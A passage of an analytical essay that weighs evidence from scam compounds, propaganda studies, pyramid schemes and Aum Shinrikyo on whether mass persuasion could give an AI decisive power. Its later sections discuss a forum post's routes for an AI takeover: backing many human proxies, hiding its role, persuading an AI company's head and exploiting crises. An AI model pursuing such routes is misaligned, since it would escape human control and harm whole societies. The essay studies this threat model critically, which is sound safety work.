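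In his model, a scammer contacts *N* people, and a share *d* of them would eventually pay. An email draws replies from a share *t* of these potential payers and from a share *f* of everyone else. Each payer brings in *G*, and each conversation with somebody who will never pay costs *C*:

profit = *N* × [*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*]

Suppose, for illustration, that a scammer emails a million people, one in 10,000 of whom would pay $2,000, and that each conversation with someone who won't pay costs the scammer $20. Suppose also that a plausible email draws replies from 80% of the potential payers and 1.5% of everyone else, while an implausible one draws replies from 50% and 0.05%.

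| | Plausible email | Implausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who would pay | 80 | 50 |
| Replies from people who would not | about 15,000 | about 500 |
| Profit | −$140,000 | $90,000 |
| Profit if each payer brings in $50,000 | $3.7 million | $2.5 million |
| Profit if a wasted conversation costs 10 cents | $158,500 | $99,950 |

The implausible email loses 30 payers but avoids about 14,500 wasted conversations, which turns a loss into a profit. The plausible email does better if victims are worth much more or conversations become much cheaper. This fits the practice in the compounds, where a single victim may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars and workers open with an ordinary, believable message, then screen people by asking questions. The Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* calls cyber fraud gangs' approach "scattergun", because they care more about scale than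 precision.

Herley reasons from scammers' costs. He did not show that they choose bad openings on purpose, and some may simply write badly. Even so, his model weakens the common inference from low response rates that nearly everyone is immune to scams. A bad email repels doubters before anyone has tried to persuade them, so the response rate doesn't show how many would have given in to a patient and believable stranger. The compounds drop people who reply slowly or have little money, so those people are also untested. They are missing from the list of victims mostly because pursuing them wasn't worth a worker's time.

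### Money, not followers

The loss estimates measure one kind of compliance, handing over money. The relationship usually ends when the victim has nothing left or realizes it is a fraud. Victims do not then work for the gang, vote as it wishes or hold territory for it. A hundred billion dollars in losses is therefore very weak evidence of how many people a stranger could recruit for a shared project.

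The total also combines the takings of many separate companies. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) quotes UNODC's regional representative, Delphine Schantz, comparing the industry to "corporate franchising". The groups use the same networks to launder money, traffic people and harvest data, and compounds sell workers to one another. Businesses can share suppliers this way without anyone directing them all.

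Some groups may be very rich, even if nobody pools the whole industry's proceeds. OHCHR reports that in October 2025 the United States seized bitcoins worth $14 billion in a case against a businessman linked to Cambodia's Prince Holding Group. That is at least 12% of estimated losses for 2025, although the fortune may have taken many years to build up. USIP says that the gangs and corrupt local elites are becoming "the most powerful criminal network of the modern era". But even the most powerful criminal network would be far from having decisive power, and gangs that must pay officials for protection still depend on those officials.

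The gangs' own staff are the closest thing they have to followers. The gangs recruit many of them through mass outreach, by placing fake job adverts on social media, so a deceptive message can get people to cross a border. Once the workers arrive, the gangs keep them at work by taking their passports, locking them in, charging them invented debts and beating those who miss their targets. Some workers knew they would be running scams and came because they needed the money, but OHCHR cites reports that they suffered the same abuse. A workforce of 300,000 is therefore poor evidence that strangers can talk large numbers of people into sustained work, because so much of the work depends on force.

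### Growth despite the raids

The industry grew between 2023 and 2025 despite government efforts to shrink it. In February 2025, some 7,000 people left scam centres on the border between Thailand and Myanmar in just over two weeks. This was one of the largest releases on record, but only about 2% of the estimated workforce. Thailand also disrupted electricity, internet access and fuel supplies to compounds across the border. OHCHR says that centres promptly resumed work or moved after raids and quickly replaced lost workers. Experts told its researchers that some operations can relocate within 24 hours.

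UNODC likewise concludes that recent police pressure has displaced the gangs without dismantling them, according to DVB's *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific* (2026). Gangs have left Myanmar and Laos for Timor-Leste, Pacific island states and parts of Africa. But enforcement can work locally. Andriyanto and colleagues report that the number of scam hubs in the Philippines fell immediately when the country banned offshore gaming companies in 2025.

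Scam losses in the region were $37 billion in 2023 and at least doubled within two years, so the 2023 level was not a ceiling. Growth has to slow at some point, though, because losses that tripled every two years would exceed the region's entire economic output in about eleven years.

To predict where the growth will slow, we would need to know what drove it. The gangs may have contacted more people, persuaded a larger share or taken more from each victim. They are also entering new markets, and UNODC found job adverts for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and several other European languages. Victims may have become more willing to report their losses. AI may also have contributed. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about it from late 2024 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, so the takings for 2025 no longer show what people achieve without AI.

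Reaching new people is the least promising source of further growth. GI-TOC cites a finding by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry and consumer group, that 57% of adults worldwide had experienced a scam in the previous 12 months. If that is right, reaching every adult on Earth would less than double the number of people scammers reach now. Large gains would have to come from more or better conversations with the people they already reach, or from asking them for something other than money.

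The gangs also achieved this growth against weak opposition. OHCHR reports complaints that some raids were "performative", and UNODC calls corruption the "primary enabler" of technology-driven organised crime in the region. The rise in losses therefore shows how much scammers can take where local officials tolerate or protect them, but it doesn't show how they would fare against a state that felt its rule was threatened.

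## Propaganda campaigns: reach against measured effect

Propaganda campaigns are a fairer test than scams of whether mass outreach can bring power, because governments run them for political ends. To judge them, we need to separate reach from effect. Reach is the number of people who could have seen a message. Effect is the difference between what those people then believed or did and what they would have believed or done without it. A platform can count reach from its own records, but nobody can observe what people would have believed or done otherwise, so researchers estimate it from similar people who missed the message.

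### Russian posts in the 2016 American election

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that 32 million Americans could have seen such content on Twitter in the eight months before the election. Twitter counted 288 million views and 1.4 million likes, shares and replies in two and a half months, or about one reaction for every 200 views.

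Eady and colleagues studied 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account details. The polling company YouGov surveyed them several times between April 2016 and the eve of the election, then asked how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed, picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian, and checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their answers more. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers makes fixed differences between people, such as where they grew up, less likely to distort the result.

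A few people had most of the Russian posts in their feeds. The top 1% of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the total, and the top 10% for 98%. If the whole country followed this pattern, about 5 million people had nearly all the posts and the other 27 million shared the remaining 2%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump. In the month before the election, the average feed had about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

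Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between the Russian posts and changes in people's views on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border. For the vote itself, their best estimate was that the posts lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so a rise of 0.78 points among them would amount to about 0.16 points across the electorate. Even if all those votes came from Hillary Clinton, the margin would change by about 0.33 points, less than half of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, one of the states that decided the election.

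The study covers only Twitter, and the researchers could see what entered people's feeds but not what they read. It was observational, so people who received many of the posts may have been changing their views for other reasons. The estimates also depend heavily on the few people with many Russian posts in their feeds, most of whom would probably have voted for Trump anyway. The study is good evidence that these posts changed few votes, but much weaker evidence about how they would affect undecided voters who saw them every day. Eady and colleagues add that the campaign may have had its largest effect indirectly, by convincing Americans that it had worked and so weakening their trust in elections.

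### China's paid commenters

China has run a much larger operation aimed at its own citizens. Many people suspected the government of hiring as many as 2 million people to post under false names, a group known as the "50c party" after the fee they supposedly earned per post. In the first large study of what these people write, *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year, or 1.2 million a day. Two million people would each average less than one post a day at that rate, so either the workforce is smaller than people suspected or posting is a minor part of the job.

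King and colleagues found that posts from the Chinese government's social media programme avoid arguing with sceptics, although most journalists and many academics had assumed that they argued for the government's side in political debates. According to Privacy International's *Chinese government social media programme seeks to distract the public*, the posts change the subject and praise the country, the regime and the Communist Party's revolutionary history. King told the Harvard Gazette, in *Behind China's viral curtain*, that they aim to distract people from topics related to actual or potential collective action, such as protests.

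The Chinese government had the staff to flood every debate with arguments and chose not to. This suggests that experienced propagandists expect little from arguing with people who disagree. But the government already holds power and mostly needs to stop its opponents from organising. Someone who wants to gain power has to get supporters to organise, and distraction doesn't help with that. The figure of 448 million posts also measures only output, not how many people read the posts or whether the distraction worked.

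### Radio in Rwanda and Germany

Comparing a radio station's listeners with everyone else is a poor way to measure its effect, because people choose what to listen to. Someone who tunes in to a station that preaches hatred may well have hated the same people before. Economists can avoid much of this problem by using differences in reception that listeners did not choose. Suppose that a hill blocks the signal to one village but not to a similar village nearby. If the village with a signal then has more violence, the broadcasts are a likely cause. In simplified form, the researchers estimate:

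violence = *a* + *b* × reception + *c* × other features of the village

*b* is the extra violence in a village with full reception compared with a similar village with none. To estimate the total violence attributable to direct reception, the researchers multiply *b* by each village's reception and add up the results. This works only if the hills have no other effect on violence, such as making a village harder for armed groups to reach, so researchers have to compare villages with similar terrain.

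In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) studied RTLM, a radio station that called for the extermination of Rwanda's Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide. He compared villages whose reception differed because of hills, and measured participation using prosecutions for genocide violence, as described in a 2009 version of the paper. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the overall violence, to the station. They included both ordinary civilians and militia members.

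Rwanda had about 7 million people at the time, so the estimate of 51,000 implies that the broadcasts led roughly 7 in every 1,000 to join in the violence. That is about 70 times the rate of one in 10,000 used earlier to illustrate AI outreach, and the act was one of the worst anyone could request. However, the estimate is much less certain than it looks. Reception is an imperfect measure of listening, since a village may have a good signal but few radios. A later re-examination also found that including radio reception did not help the model predict violence in villages left out of the calculation.

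Germany offers an unusual test because control of the radio changed hands while the listeners stayed the same. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared places with radio reception to places without it. Between 1930 and early 1933, political news on the radio had an anti-Nazi slant, and they found that access to radio significantly reduced the Nazi share of the vote. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and the Nazis took over the radio.

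Adena and colleagues found that radio raised the Nazi vote in the election that March, reversing its earlier effect within five weeks. A change that fast is hard to explain by lasting differences between places with good and bad reception. Part of it may have come from silencing the earlier anti-Nazi news, which a foreign influence operation usually cannot do. Radio later helped the Nazis enrol party members and encouraged people to denounce Jews. The propaganda worked best where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, and it reduced support for anti-Semitic policies where such prejudice had been weak.

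Both broadcasters had a state behind them. The Journalist's Resource calls RTLM a key outlet for Rwanda's Hutu-led government, and armed militias were ready to use the people it stirred up. The Nazis gained control of German radio by gaining the chancellorship. These cases show that propaganda can get people to join a party, inform on their neighbours and kill, but not that it can do so for someone without a government, police or armed followers. A person who commits a crime for a stranger online can expect prison rather than the official approval a Rwandan could expect for obeying the radio.

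### Operations that used ChatGPT

So far, propagandists have used AI mostly to aid older methods. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators worked in Latin America through a front called the Social Research Center. Its local employees apparently did their research without knowing they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

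Their widest-reaching success began in Peru, where the operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The school complied because it thought the request came from its own superiors, so the operators didn't need to change anybody's mind about Ukraine.

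The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write well enough to be published by legitimate outlets, which an Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years ago.

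OpenAI rates propaganda campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for a message that stays within one community or platform, to 6, for one that triggers a policy change or concrete action such as violence. The ratings below come from Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

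| Operation | Main method | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Five campaigns from China, Iran, Israel and Russia, 2024 | Social media posts and comments | No higher than 2 |
| Iranian commenting, 2026 | Batches of comments in English and Persian | 2 |
| Iranian articles, 2026 | Invented journalists who pitched to real editors | 4 |
| Russian campaign in Latin America, 2026 | A front organisation, forgeries and impersonation | 5 |

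The Russian campaign was the first OpenAI had rated at 5, but the higher score is weak evidence of what AI added. Bot Mutiny reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. OpenAI thought that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. It also warned that the Russians took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The scale measures how far a story spreads, so a politician who repeats a story to condemn it can raise the score without anyone changing their views.

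A convincing front doesn't guarantee an audience either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute had research papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, but its posts reached few people.

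Among 30 covert operations that OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. If this pattern holds generally, editors and other trusted intermediaries limit propaganda more than the supply of text does. An AI might then gain very little reach by writing a thousand times as many comments, but could gain a lot by fooling more editors. However, the sample includes only operations that OpenAI caught, so it would miss a group that ran its own AI model and kept its accounts hidden.

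### Why most propaganda changes little

Sceptics think we should expect these modest results. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections. The outsized effects that many predicted for 2024 did not happen, and traditional sources of influence mattered more than AI. Persuasion is hard even with good tools, according to an article in Government Technology. People usually adjust their beliefs when they learn something new, but often only slightly, and the adjustment rarely changes what they do. Political parties spend enormous sums on persuasion and get very small effects.

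Evidence that campaigns have small effects predates AI. Eady and colleagues cite an analysis of 59 experiments on political advertising, which estimated an effect on vote choice of 0.7 percentage points, not clearly different from zero. They also cite a study of Hitler's campaign speeches between 1927 and 1933. The researchers chose this case because they thought strong effects were especially likely, but they also found little effect.

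One reason is that readers have limited attention. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, Russian posts made up about 3% of the posts from Russian accounts, news media and politicians in the average respondent's feed. If the Russian accounts had posted ten times as much while the others didn't, their share would have risen to about 22%. If news media and politicians had also posted ten times as much, the Russian share would have stayed at 3%, and the feed would have contained 1,450 such posts a day, more than anyone could read. Being able to produce more text therefore helps a propagandist only while competitors can't do the same or readers have time to spare.

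Demand also limits what propaganda can achieve. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that people often look for information that justifies what they already want to believe. On this view, propaganda mostly attracts people who wanted something like it, and adding more converts few others. This fits the findings that strong Republicans saw a disproportionate share of the Russian posts and that Nazi broadcasts backfired in places where few people shared the prejudice they promoted.

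These explanations support premise 3 of the bounding argument, at least for posts and broadcasts. Readers would be just as busy and attached to their beliefs if an AI wrote the posts. Conversations are less directly comparable, because the other person has already agreed to pay attention, and experiments with AI chats have produced larger changes of opinion. Demand also limits conversion much more than it limits recruitment, because an operator who wants helpers can ignore opponents and look for people who already agree, and wide reach makes such people easier to find.

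### What an average can hide

The average effect is the right measure for an election campaign, where every vote counts once and many small changes can add up to a victory, but it is a poor measure for an operator who wants a few people to do a great deal. If, hypothetically, the Russian posts had made one in 10,000 of the 32 million Americans they reached willing to do almost anything the operators asked, the operators would have gained 3,200 devoted followers, but the average effect would have been only 0.01 percentage points. The margin of error in Eady and colleagues' estimate for voting was nearly 100 times as large.

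A survey of that size would probably have missed these people. About 940 respondents had at least one Russian post in their feeds, so the chance that any of them was a devoted follower would be about 9%. By the rule of three, the researchers would have needed about 30,000 such respondents for a 95% chance of including one. They also asked about opinions and votes, so they might not have recognised a recruit among the respondents.

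Averages can also hide strong but opposite reactions. If a broadcast raised support for a policy by five points in half of a country's towns and lowered it by five in the rest, the national average would show no effect. Nazi radio had opposite effects in different places, though they did not cancel out exactly. An operator who can tell which places or people will respond well could send the message only to them and avoid the backlash.

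Some effects also spread from person to person. In Rwanda, the broadcasts increased militia violence in villages near those with reception, and Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that this spillover caused more militia violence than direct exposure did. Simply comparing people who received a message with people who did not would understate such an effect, because some of the second group would have heard it from the first. Eady and colleagues could also have missed such influence if people with Russian posts in their feeds persuaded friends who had none.

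None of this shows that the Russian posts created any devoted followers. Anyone could claim rare, dramatic effects for an advertisement that failed to move the average, so the claim needs its own evidence. Opinion surveys are a poor source. Records of what people did, such as prosecutions, party membership and denunciations, are much better. The radio studies used such records, but the behaviour they found took place under governments that encouraged it. State agencies have also recruited individual saboteurs online, but we can't use a list of those who agreed to work out how many refused.

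## Cases in which mass appeals led to power

The second premise of the bounding argument is that nobody has gained decisive power by contacting millions of people. One clear counterexample would refute it. The most likely counterexamples are frauds large enough to destabilise a country and political movements that went on to rule one. For each case, we need to know what power the organisers gained, over whom, and what they had besides an audience.

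### Albania's pyramid schemes

A pyramid scheme pays its early investors with money from later ones, and it collapses when new money runs short. In *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes*, published by the International Monetary Fund, Jarvis (2000) reports that about two-thirds of Albanians had invested in such schemes by the end of 1996. At their peak, the schemes owed investors the equivalent of almost half of the country's GDP. In a table in his longer paper, *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (2000), depositors make up 51% of the population and the debts equal 64% of GDP. The table probably double-counts people who invested in two schemes, and it lacks depositor numbers for two of the eight main companies, so the true share of Albanians who invested is uncertain.

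On either figure, the schemes won over a share of the population thousands of times as large as the one in 10,000 used earlier to illustrate AI outreach. But they offered people money, and they did pay early investors, so the news spread by word of mouth. A scheme called Xhafferi started in 1996 and by that November was promising to triple deposits in three months. When it collapsed, it had nearly 1.2 million depositors in a country of about 3.5 million people.

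Several companies used their money to win political allies, donating to the ruling Democratic Party's 1996 campaign and paying for advertisements on its candidates' posters. The prime minister and the speaker of parliament accepted medals from VEFA, the company with the largest debts, and President Sali Berisha publicly defended the companies against suspicions of money laundering.

These friendships protected the companies better than a large following did. The government finally acted in January 1997, freezing the bank accounts of Xhafferi and a similar scheme, Populli. Together they had about 88% of the depositors in Jarvis's table, but he describes them as two of the least politically connected schemes. VEFA had only 85,000 depositors, but the government let it keep advertising on television during the worst of the violence that followed.

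That violence began when Gjallica, another large company, went bankrupt in January. Its investors rioted in the southern city of Vlorë, and the riots spread. Most of the army and police deserted, people looted almost a million weapons, and some 2,000 people died. The government resigned in March. It had already lost much of its authority in the May 1996 elections, which many Albanians believed it had rigged.

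The opposition Socialist Party won the next elections, and the people who ran the schemes either fled or went to jail. But they had fought closure in the courts and threatened the state-appointed administrators, and one company had what Jarvis calls "a virtual private army of security guards". The administrators did not control all the companies until March 1998, a year after the government fell. Mass outreach had helped to bring down a government, but nobody had planned this, and the people who did the outreach lost almost everything.

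### Mavrodi's seat in parliament

Sergei Mavrodi, who ran the Russian pyramid scheme MMM, won public office. MMM collapsed in July 1994 with the savings of an estimated 5 million to 10 million investors, and the authorities jailed him on tax charges. He got out by collecting enough signatures to stand in a by-election for the Duma, the lower house of parliament. The Moscow Times' *MMM's Mavrodi Voted Into Duma* reports that he won nearly 27% of the vote, while his closest rivals got about 14% each. Only 30% of the district's 500,000 voters turned out, so he won with about 40,000 votes.

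The terms of his release barred Sergei Mavrodi from leaving Moscow, so he relied on television and surrogates and never campaigned in the district. But about 36,000 MMM shareholders lived there, and he had told investors that the company's offices would reopen and pay them if he won. We don't know how many voted for him, but they had a strong financial reason to, which a stranger seeking their votes could not have given them.

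Mavrodi openly said that he wanted the seat because the authorities could not arrest a deputy without the Duma's approval. The seat gave him little beyond that protection. The Duma at first refused to confirm his election, which left him without the right to speak or vote, according to The Moscow Times' *Duma Refuses to Approve Mavrodi*. The Duma confirmed him more than 11 weeks after the election, the paper's *Mavrodi Accepted Into Duma* reports. He went to the Duma once in his first year as a deputy.

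Mavrodi then tried to turn his investors into a national party. The Moscow Times' *Mavrodi Wages 'War' As State Blocks Party* reports that the election commission refused to register it in 1995 because he had promised that shareholders who joined would get their compensation first. About 70 million Russians voted that December, and parties needed 5% of the vote to win seats from their national lists. If 5 million investors had all voted for his party, it would have received about 7%. The refusal may therefore have kept a small party out of parliament, but that share would have been far too small to form a government.

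In October 1995 the Duma voted overwhelmingly to take away Sergei Mavrodi's seat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Duma Expels Mavrodi, Questions Parliamentary Immunity*. The seat had given him about a year of legal protection but no control over anyone. He ran for president in 1996, and after his arrest in 2003 he was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, according to a note the Moscow Times added to Liesman's *MMM's Sergei Mavrodi, Behind the Hype* (1994) when it reprinted the article on his death in 2018.

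### Protection for scam compounds

The owners of Southeast Asia's scam compounds have sought protection without running for office. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of the Treasury accused the Karen National Army, a militia on Myanmar's border with Thailand, of leasing land to criminal groups, guarding their compounds and selling them electricity (*Treasury Sanctions Burma Warlord and Militia Tied to Cyber Scam Operations*). It also alleged that ties to Myanmar's military had helped the militia's criminal business. The militia denied the accusations, according to Khaosod English's *US Imposes Sanctions on Myanmar Ethnic Militia for ‘Facilitating Cyber Scams’* (2025).

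More recent allegations describe a similar trade. In November 2026 the United States sanctioned two commanders of another armed group, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, which it accuses of guarding compounds and allowing them to operate (Newsroom America, *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Scam Center Operator and Burma Militia Commanders*, 2026). That month, local people in the transport business alleged that soldiers at checkpoints were charging $290 to $2,900 for each vehicle carrying scam operators (Karen News, *Cash bribes buy passage for telecom scammers at Myanmar junta checkpoints*, 2026). Residents and officials also say that the Karen National Army provides armed escorts for operators who are moving (Burma News International, *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*).

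In Cambodia, the alleged protector was himself a businessman, Chen Zhi, who headed the Prince Group. The Treasury says that Zhao Hui, who ran his own scam compound, leased another from the Prince Group and paid protection fees to Chen. Chen, whose bitcoins the United States had already seized, was rich and influential and had become a Cambodian citizen, but Cambodia still arrested him and extradited him to China, according to Greig (2026), in *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates*.

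Other protectors may have fared better. In August 2026 Cambodia announced the "complete eradication" of large-scale online scam operations. An anti-trafficking consultant quoted in ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) called confidence in this claim "severely misplaced". Two months later, The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reported that hardly any of the powerful people the United States had linked to the scams had been arrested.

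If the allegations are right, the gangs bought protection from people who already had soldiers, land or political connections. A militia can evict a gang that stops paying, while the gang has no comparable hold over the militia. The gangs' money still helps armed groups that control territory keep their fighters. Mass outreach can therefore help fund power held by people other than those who sent the messages.

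### The efficient market for power

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, describes a debate about whether an AI could talk its way to power. The author's opponent argued that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, prices already reflect what people know, so there are no easy profits. Similarly, if contacting millions of people were an easy way to rule a country, somebody would already have done it, or others would have learned to stop it. The opponent added that a computer system can be fine one minute and hacked the next, whereas people in a society notice strange events, adapt to them and push back.

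The frauds partly support this view, since someone eventually pushed back in each case, but the delays varied widely. Russia jailed Mavrodi within weeks of MMM's collapse. Albania's central bank governor, almost alone, began urging action against the pyramid schemes in September 1995. The government froze no accounts for another 16 months, by which time it was too late to prevent the collapse.

The analogy with finance is also imperfect because a trader who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it, whereas someone who opposes a dangerous movement usually bears the burden personally and shares the benefit with everyone else. Some people even gain by ignoring the danger, as Albania's ruling party did when it accepted the companies' donations. We should therefore expect the market for power to correct itself more slowly than a stock market.

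The author replied to the opponent by pointing to Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte. If these men could take over a country, a superhuman AI should be able to choose ambitious people as its human proxies and help them do the same. The AI could support many of them, then put more effort into those who made progress. The author expects an AI to have much quicker routes to power and uses this one only to show that success is possible.

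The opponent might answer that dictators never fully take over, because other people still constrain them. The author thinks dictators had enough power for an AI's purposes, since they could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, and Stalin did get the atomic bomb. That reply is reasonable if the AI wants a country's factories, but decisive power in the sense used here also requires prevailing over other states, and other states defeated Hitler.

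### How far a portfolio of proxies would help

The post concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, but argues that the successful ones were not merely lucky, because a conscious plan to seize power is far more common among dictators than in the general population. This is good evidence that ambition helps, but it doesn't tell us how likely an ambitious person is to succeed. If 5,000 people in a country want to rule it and one of them does, the ruler had the ambition, but so did the other 99.98%, who failed. These failures are easy to overlook because we remember people like Lenin and have forgotten nearly all of the others.

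Backing many proxies is meant to overcome such odds. Suppose each proxy has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of taking over a country. About 700 proxies would then give the AI an even chance of at least one success. But if each proxy also has an independent 1% chance of revealing who was helping them, the chance that all 700 keep the secret is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. Exposure might not ruin the plan where the authorities are weak or slow, but every other government would then know what to look for. The AI could hide its role from the proxies, but directing them would then be harder.

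The proxies' chances are unlikely to be independent. Two proxies in one country would compete for the same position, and in calm times all 700 might fail for the same reason. Rivals could also use AI. A commenter on the post suggests that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power and power would end up more evenly spread. This would not happen if one side had a much better system than everyone else.

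The author also describes a route that needs very few people, in which an AI wins over the head of an AI company whose products reach almost a billion users and help write much of the world's software. This may be a serious danger, but scams and propaganda campaigns are a poor guide to it, because it depends on persuading one particular person rather than finding the few among millions who will comply.

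### What Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte had

None of the three men came to power through mass appeals alone.

| Leader | Public support | Crisis | How he took power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonaparte, 1799 | Fame from his military victories | A decade of revolution and war, and a discredited government | Politicians inside the government planned a coup with him, and troops carried it out |
| Lenin, 1917 | About a quarter of the vote in an election held just after he took power | The First World War and the fall of the monarchy | Armed workers, soldiers and sailors seized the capital |
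| Hitler, 1933 | 37% of the vote at his best free election | The Depression, with about 6 million Germans out of work | President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor |

Bonaparte is the post's weakest example. He commanded soldiers before he sought political power, and the author concedes that he was more of an opportunist than a planner. In the election of November 1917, the Socialist Revolutionaries won far more votes than Lenin's party. When the new assembly met in January, Lenin's government had more armed men where it needed them and closed the assembly by force.

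The Nazi vote shows how much a crisis can change the response to the same leader. In May 1928, after Hitler had led the party for almost seven years, it won 2.6% of the vote. As the Depression deepened, its share rose to 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. The party had also improved its organisation, so the economy doesn't explain the whole increase. But a fourteenfold rise in four years is much larger than the effects researchers have found for his speeches or political advertising. The Nazi vote then fell to 33.1% in November 1932, and two months later conservative politicians who thought they could control Hitler helped make him chancellor. Nazi-controlled radio propaganda began only after his appointment.

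Lenin and Hitler also had organisations whose members met in person. The Bolsheviks recruited in factories and barracks, and the Nazis had local branches and several hundred thousand stormtroopers. Members could see who turned up, learn whom to trust and occupy a street or a building together. Millions of people who have each agreed with a stranger online cannot do these things until somebody brings them together.

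The post gives three reasons why the need for a crisis might not stop an AI. Lenin failed for years before the war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could wait too. Revolutionaries can also destabilize a stable society, and much of Lenin's writing is advice on how to do so. Finally, AI itself may cause a crisis, for example by putting many people out of work.

Waiting is a plausible strategy for a person or government that uses AI, but it is harder for an AI acting on its own, because its developer may replace it within months. The claim about unemployment is also plausible, but an unemployment crisis would help every ambitious group, not only the AI's proxies. The post's examples give the least support to the claim that revolutionaries can create their own crisis, since Lenin did not start the First World War and Hitler did not cause the Depression.

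Albania is better evidence for that claim than anything in the post. A mass appeal by a few companies created the crisis that brought down its government, although the state was already weak. The companies had no party ready to take over, so the Socialists benefited. An operator who ran such a scheme, expected it to collapse and controlled an opposition party might have gained control of the country. Nobody has done this, and the operator would have had to hide the scheme's connection to the party from hundreds of thousands of angry investors.

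The post's author also concedes that converting adults is hard because they already hold competing beliefs, and thinks that religions have grown mostly through births, conquest and adoption by rulers. As evidence that AI can do better, the author offers "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions during long conversations with a chatbot, and some wreck their lives for no gain. The author accepts that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. These cases show that an AI can have a very strong effect on a few people, but a deluded person may be little use to an organisation that needs reliable work.

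### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo shows how far a small and very committed following can get in a stable country. Shoko Asahara founded it in the 1980s and attracted members through yoga classes, books, magazines and videos. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and claimed many more in Russia. More than 1,000 had left their families, handed over their property and moved into its communes. Estimates of its wealth vary widely, with some as high as $1 billion.

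Roughly one in 12,500 of Japan's approximately 125 million people belonged to Aum. This is close to the illustrative rate of one in 10,000, but it is not a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many people the movement approached. Its members included chemists, doctors and engineers, and they worked towards a single goal under one leader, so Aum had much of what the scam gangs and Mavrodi's investors lacked.

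Aum first sought power openly. Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament in 1990, and all lost. The movement then turned to weapons, and its chemists learned to make the nerve agent sarin. Members released it in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack killed 13 people and injured thousands.

The state was slow to react and then overwhelmed the movement. After the Matsumoto attack, the police first suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning, and they did not raid Aum's buildings until two days after the subway attack. They arrested Asahara in May 1995. A court ordered Aum dissolved as a religious corporation later that year, and Japan executed him and 12 followers in 2018. Aum had complete control over some of its 10,000 members, a great deal of money and a chemical weapon, but it gained no control over the country.

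Aum's failure is consistent with the idea that a movement needs a crisis to gain power, but doesn't prove it, because Aum had other weaknesses. Its beliefs were bizarre, it had few allies in the army or politics, and its leader chose mass murder, which turned almost everyone against it. A more patient group with the same resources might have achieved more, though it would still have faced a working government with more than 200,000 police officers.

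### Never, rarely or only in a crisis

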